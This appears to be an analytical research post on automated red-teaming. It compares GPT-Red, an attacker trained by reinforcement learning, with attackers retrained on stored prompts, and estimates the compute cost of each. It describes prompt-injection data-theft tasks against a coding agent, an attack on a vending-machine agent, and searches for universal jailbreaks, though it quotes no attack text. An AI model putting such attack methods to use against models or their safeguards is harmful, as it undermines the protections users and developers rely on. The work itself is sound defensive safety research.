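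GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks in a set of ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine, then achieved all three of its objectives against the real agent.

Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT models it had not trained against, including earlier ones through GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. This resembles re-scoring stored prompts, and it suggests that old attacks remain useful when the new target is weaker than the one they were written for. However, a developer's new model is usually stronger than the last.

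### Whether GPT-Red's training is on-policy

Wallace and colleagues say only that they "use RL" on pairs of rollouts and rewards. They don't name the algorithm, mention a replay buffer, or say how many updates can pass between generating a rollout and training on it. In the loop they describe, each update follows the rollouts of the same round, which looks on-policy. But a run of this size has to coordinate many machines and very long rollouts, so it could easily use asynchronous training. GPT-Red is therefore evidence for continued reinforcement learning with fresh rollouts, but not for strict on-policy training.

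*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system that trains an attacker, a target and a judge in turn, all with GRPO. The attacker is rewarded for succeeding against several models and penalized for prompts that resemble its earlier successes. After 3,200 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate had risen from 21.84% to 67.75% on Qwen3-8B and from 13% to 32% on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both test models stayed fixed, so the gains came from the attacker.

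Tan and colleagues store successful attacks but use them only to measure similarity. With little extra compute, they could have also trained a new attacker on these attacks by maximum likelihood and provided the comparison that self-play research still lacks.

### A cost paid once and a cost per target

A reusable attacker has a large training cost F and then a smaller cost q for testing each target. With stored prompts, there is one search with cost S, followed by a cost c for re-scoring and retraining on each target. For n targets, the totals are F + nq and S + nc. The reusable attacker becomes cheaper when

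n > (F − S) / (c − q)

provided that q is less than c. Otherwise it never does.

In a rough calculation from the published figures, F is about 720 processor-hours for the general-purpose attacker and S is about 42 for the GFlowNet search. Re-scoring the old successes and retraining GPT-2 takes an estimated 3.1 processor-hours per target. The general-purpose system produced and scored about 700 attacks per processor-hour during training, so testing a target with 1,000 attacks would take at most 1.4 processor-hours. The reusable attacker would therefore need about 400 targets before it used less total processor time than the GFlowNet method. This calculation treats an hour on an H100 as equal to one on the older and slower A100, which favours the reusable attacker.

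Most of the difference, however, comes from the size of the attacker. The general-purpose model has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Retraining a model of that size with the same settings might take 130 hours per target instead of 2, and the reusable attacker would then save compute after five or six targets. If a tenth of the training were enough, it would take about 50 targets. Retraining for every target takes very little compute with GPT-2, but it could take a lot with an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red, even if the training made no calls to the target.

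The number of test-time queries per attack, q, also varies. If GPT-Red made 50 queries to its target for each attack it submitted, a developer who wanted 32,000 attacks for safety fine-tuning would need 1.6 million target responses, as many as the whole GFlowNet search. An attacker retrained on stored prompts writes each attack in one attempt. Test-time queries make more sense for a few difficult and important scenarios, where the attacker can use what it learns about the target.

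F may also recur with every generation or two of target models. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, those that arrive in the user's own message. GPT-Red can still test other models, but it now reveals little about the newest one's weakness to direct injections. OpenAI had already trained a series of weaker predecessors to GPT-Red over six months, and it plans to train stronger successors.

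Each new search also takes compute. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 hours on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. That is nearly 17,000 times as long as Lee and colleagues' search. The documentation doesn't give a figure for training GPT-Red, but it shows that a company with a strong automated attacker may still run very large searches.

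### The missing comparison

These results don't show whether reinforcement learning beats likelihood training with the same amount of compute. The two-stage attackers write single sentences to get small models to produce harmful text, and a safety classifier determines whether each attack succeeded. GPT-Red plants instructions in the materials that much larger agents work with, and programs or language models check for a specific outcome. GPT-Red also had far more compute and started from a far more capable model. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of the training method.

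Neither the NVIDIA nor the OpenAI experiments included an attacker trained only on stored prompts. NVIDIA could add one using one-fifteenth of the target responses that reinforcement learning needed. If the untrained attacker wrote one attack for each of the 36,220 inputs and about a third succeeded, there would be about 12,000 successful attacks to train on. Each would answer a different input, so the attacker would have to keep responding to the goal it was given, which should limit mode collapse. With as many target responses as reinforcement learning needed, the researchers could run 15 rounds of collection and training, each starting from a better attacker.

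For GPT-Red, the equivalent would be to save the successful attacks from the whole self-play run, along with the drafts and reasoning that led to each one, and train a fresh copy of GPT-5.5 on them. If that copy performed as well as GPT-Red on new scenarios, OpenAI would still have needed self-play to discover the attacks, but could train later attackers on the saved attacks without repeating it.
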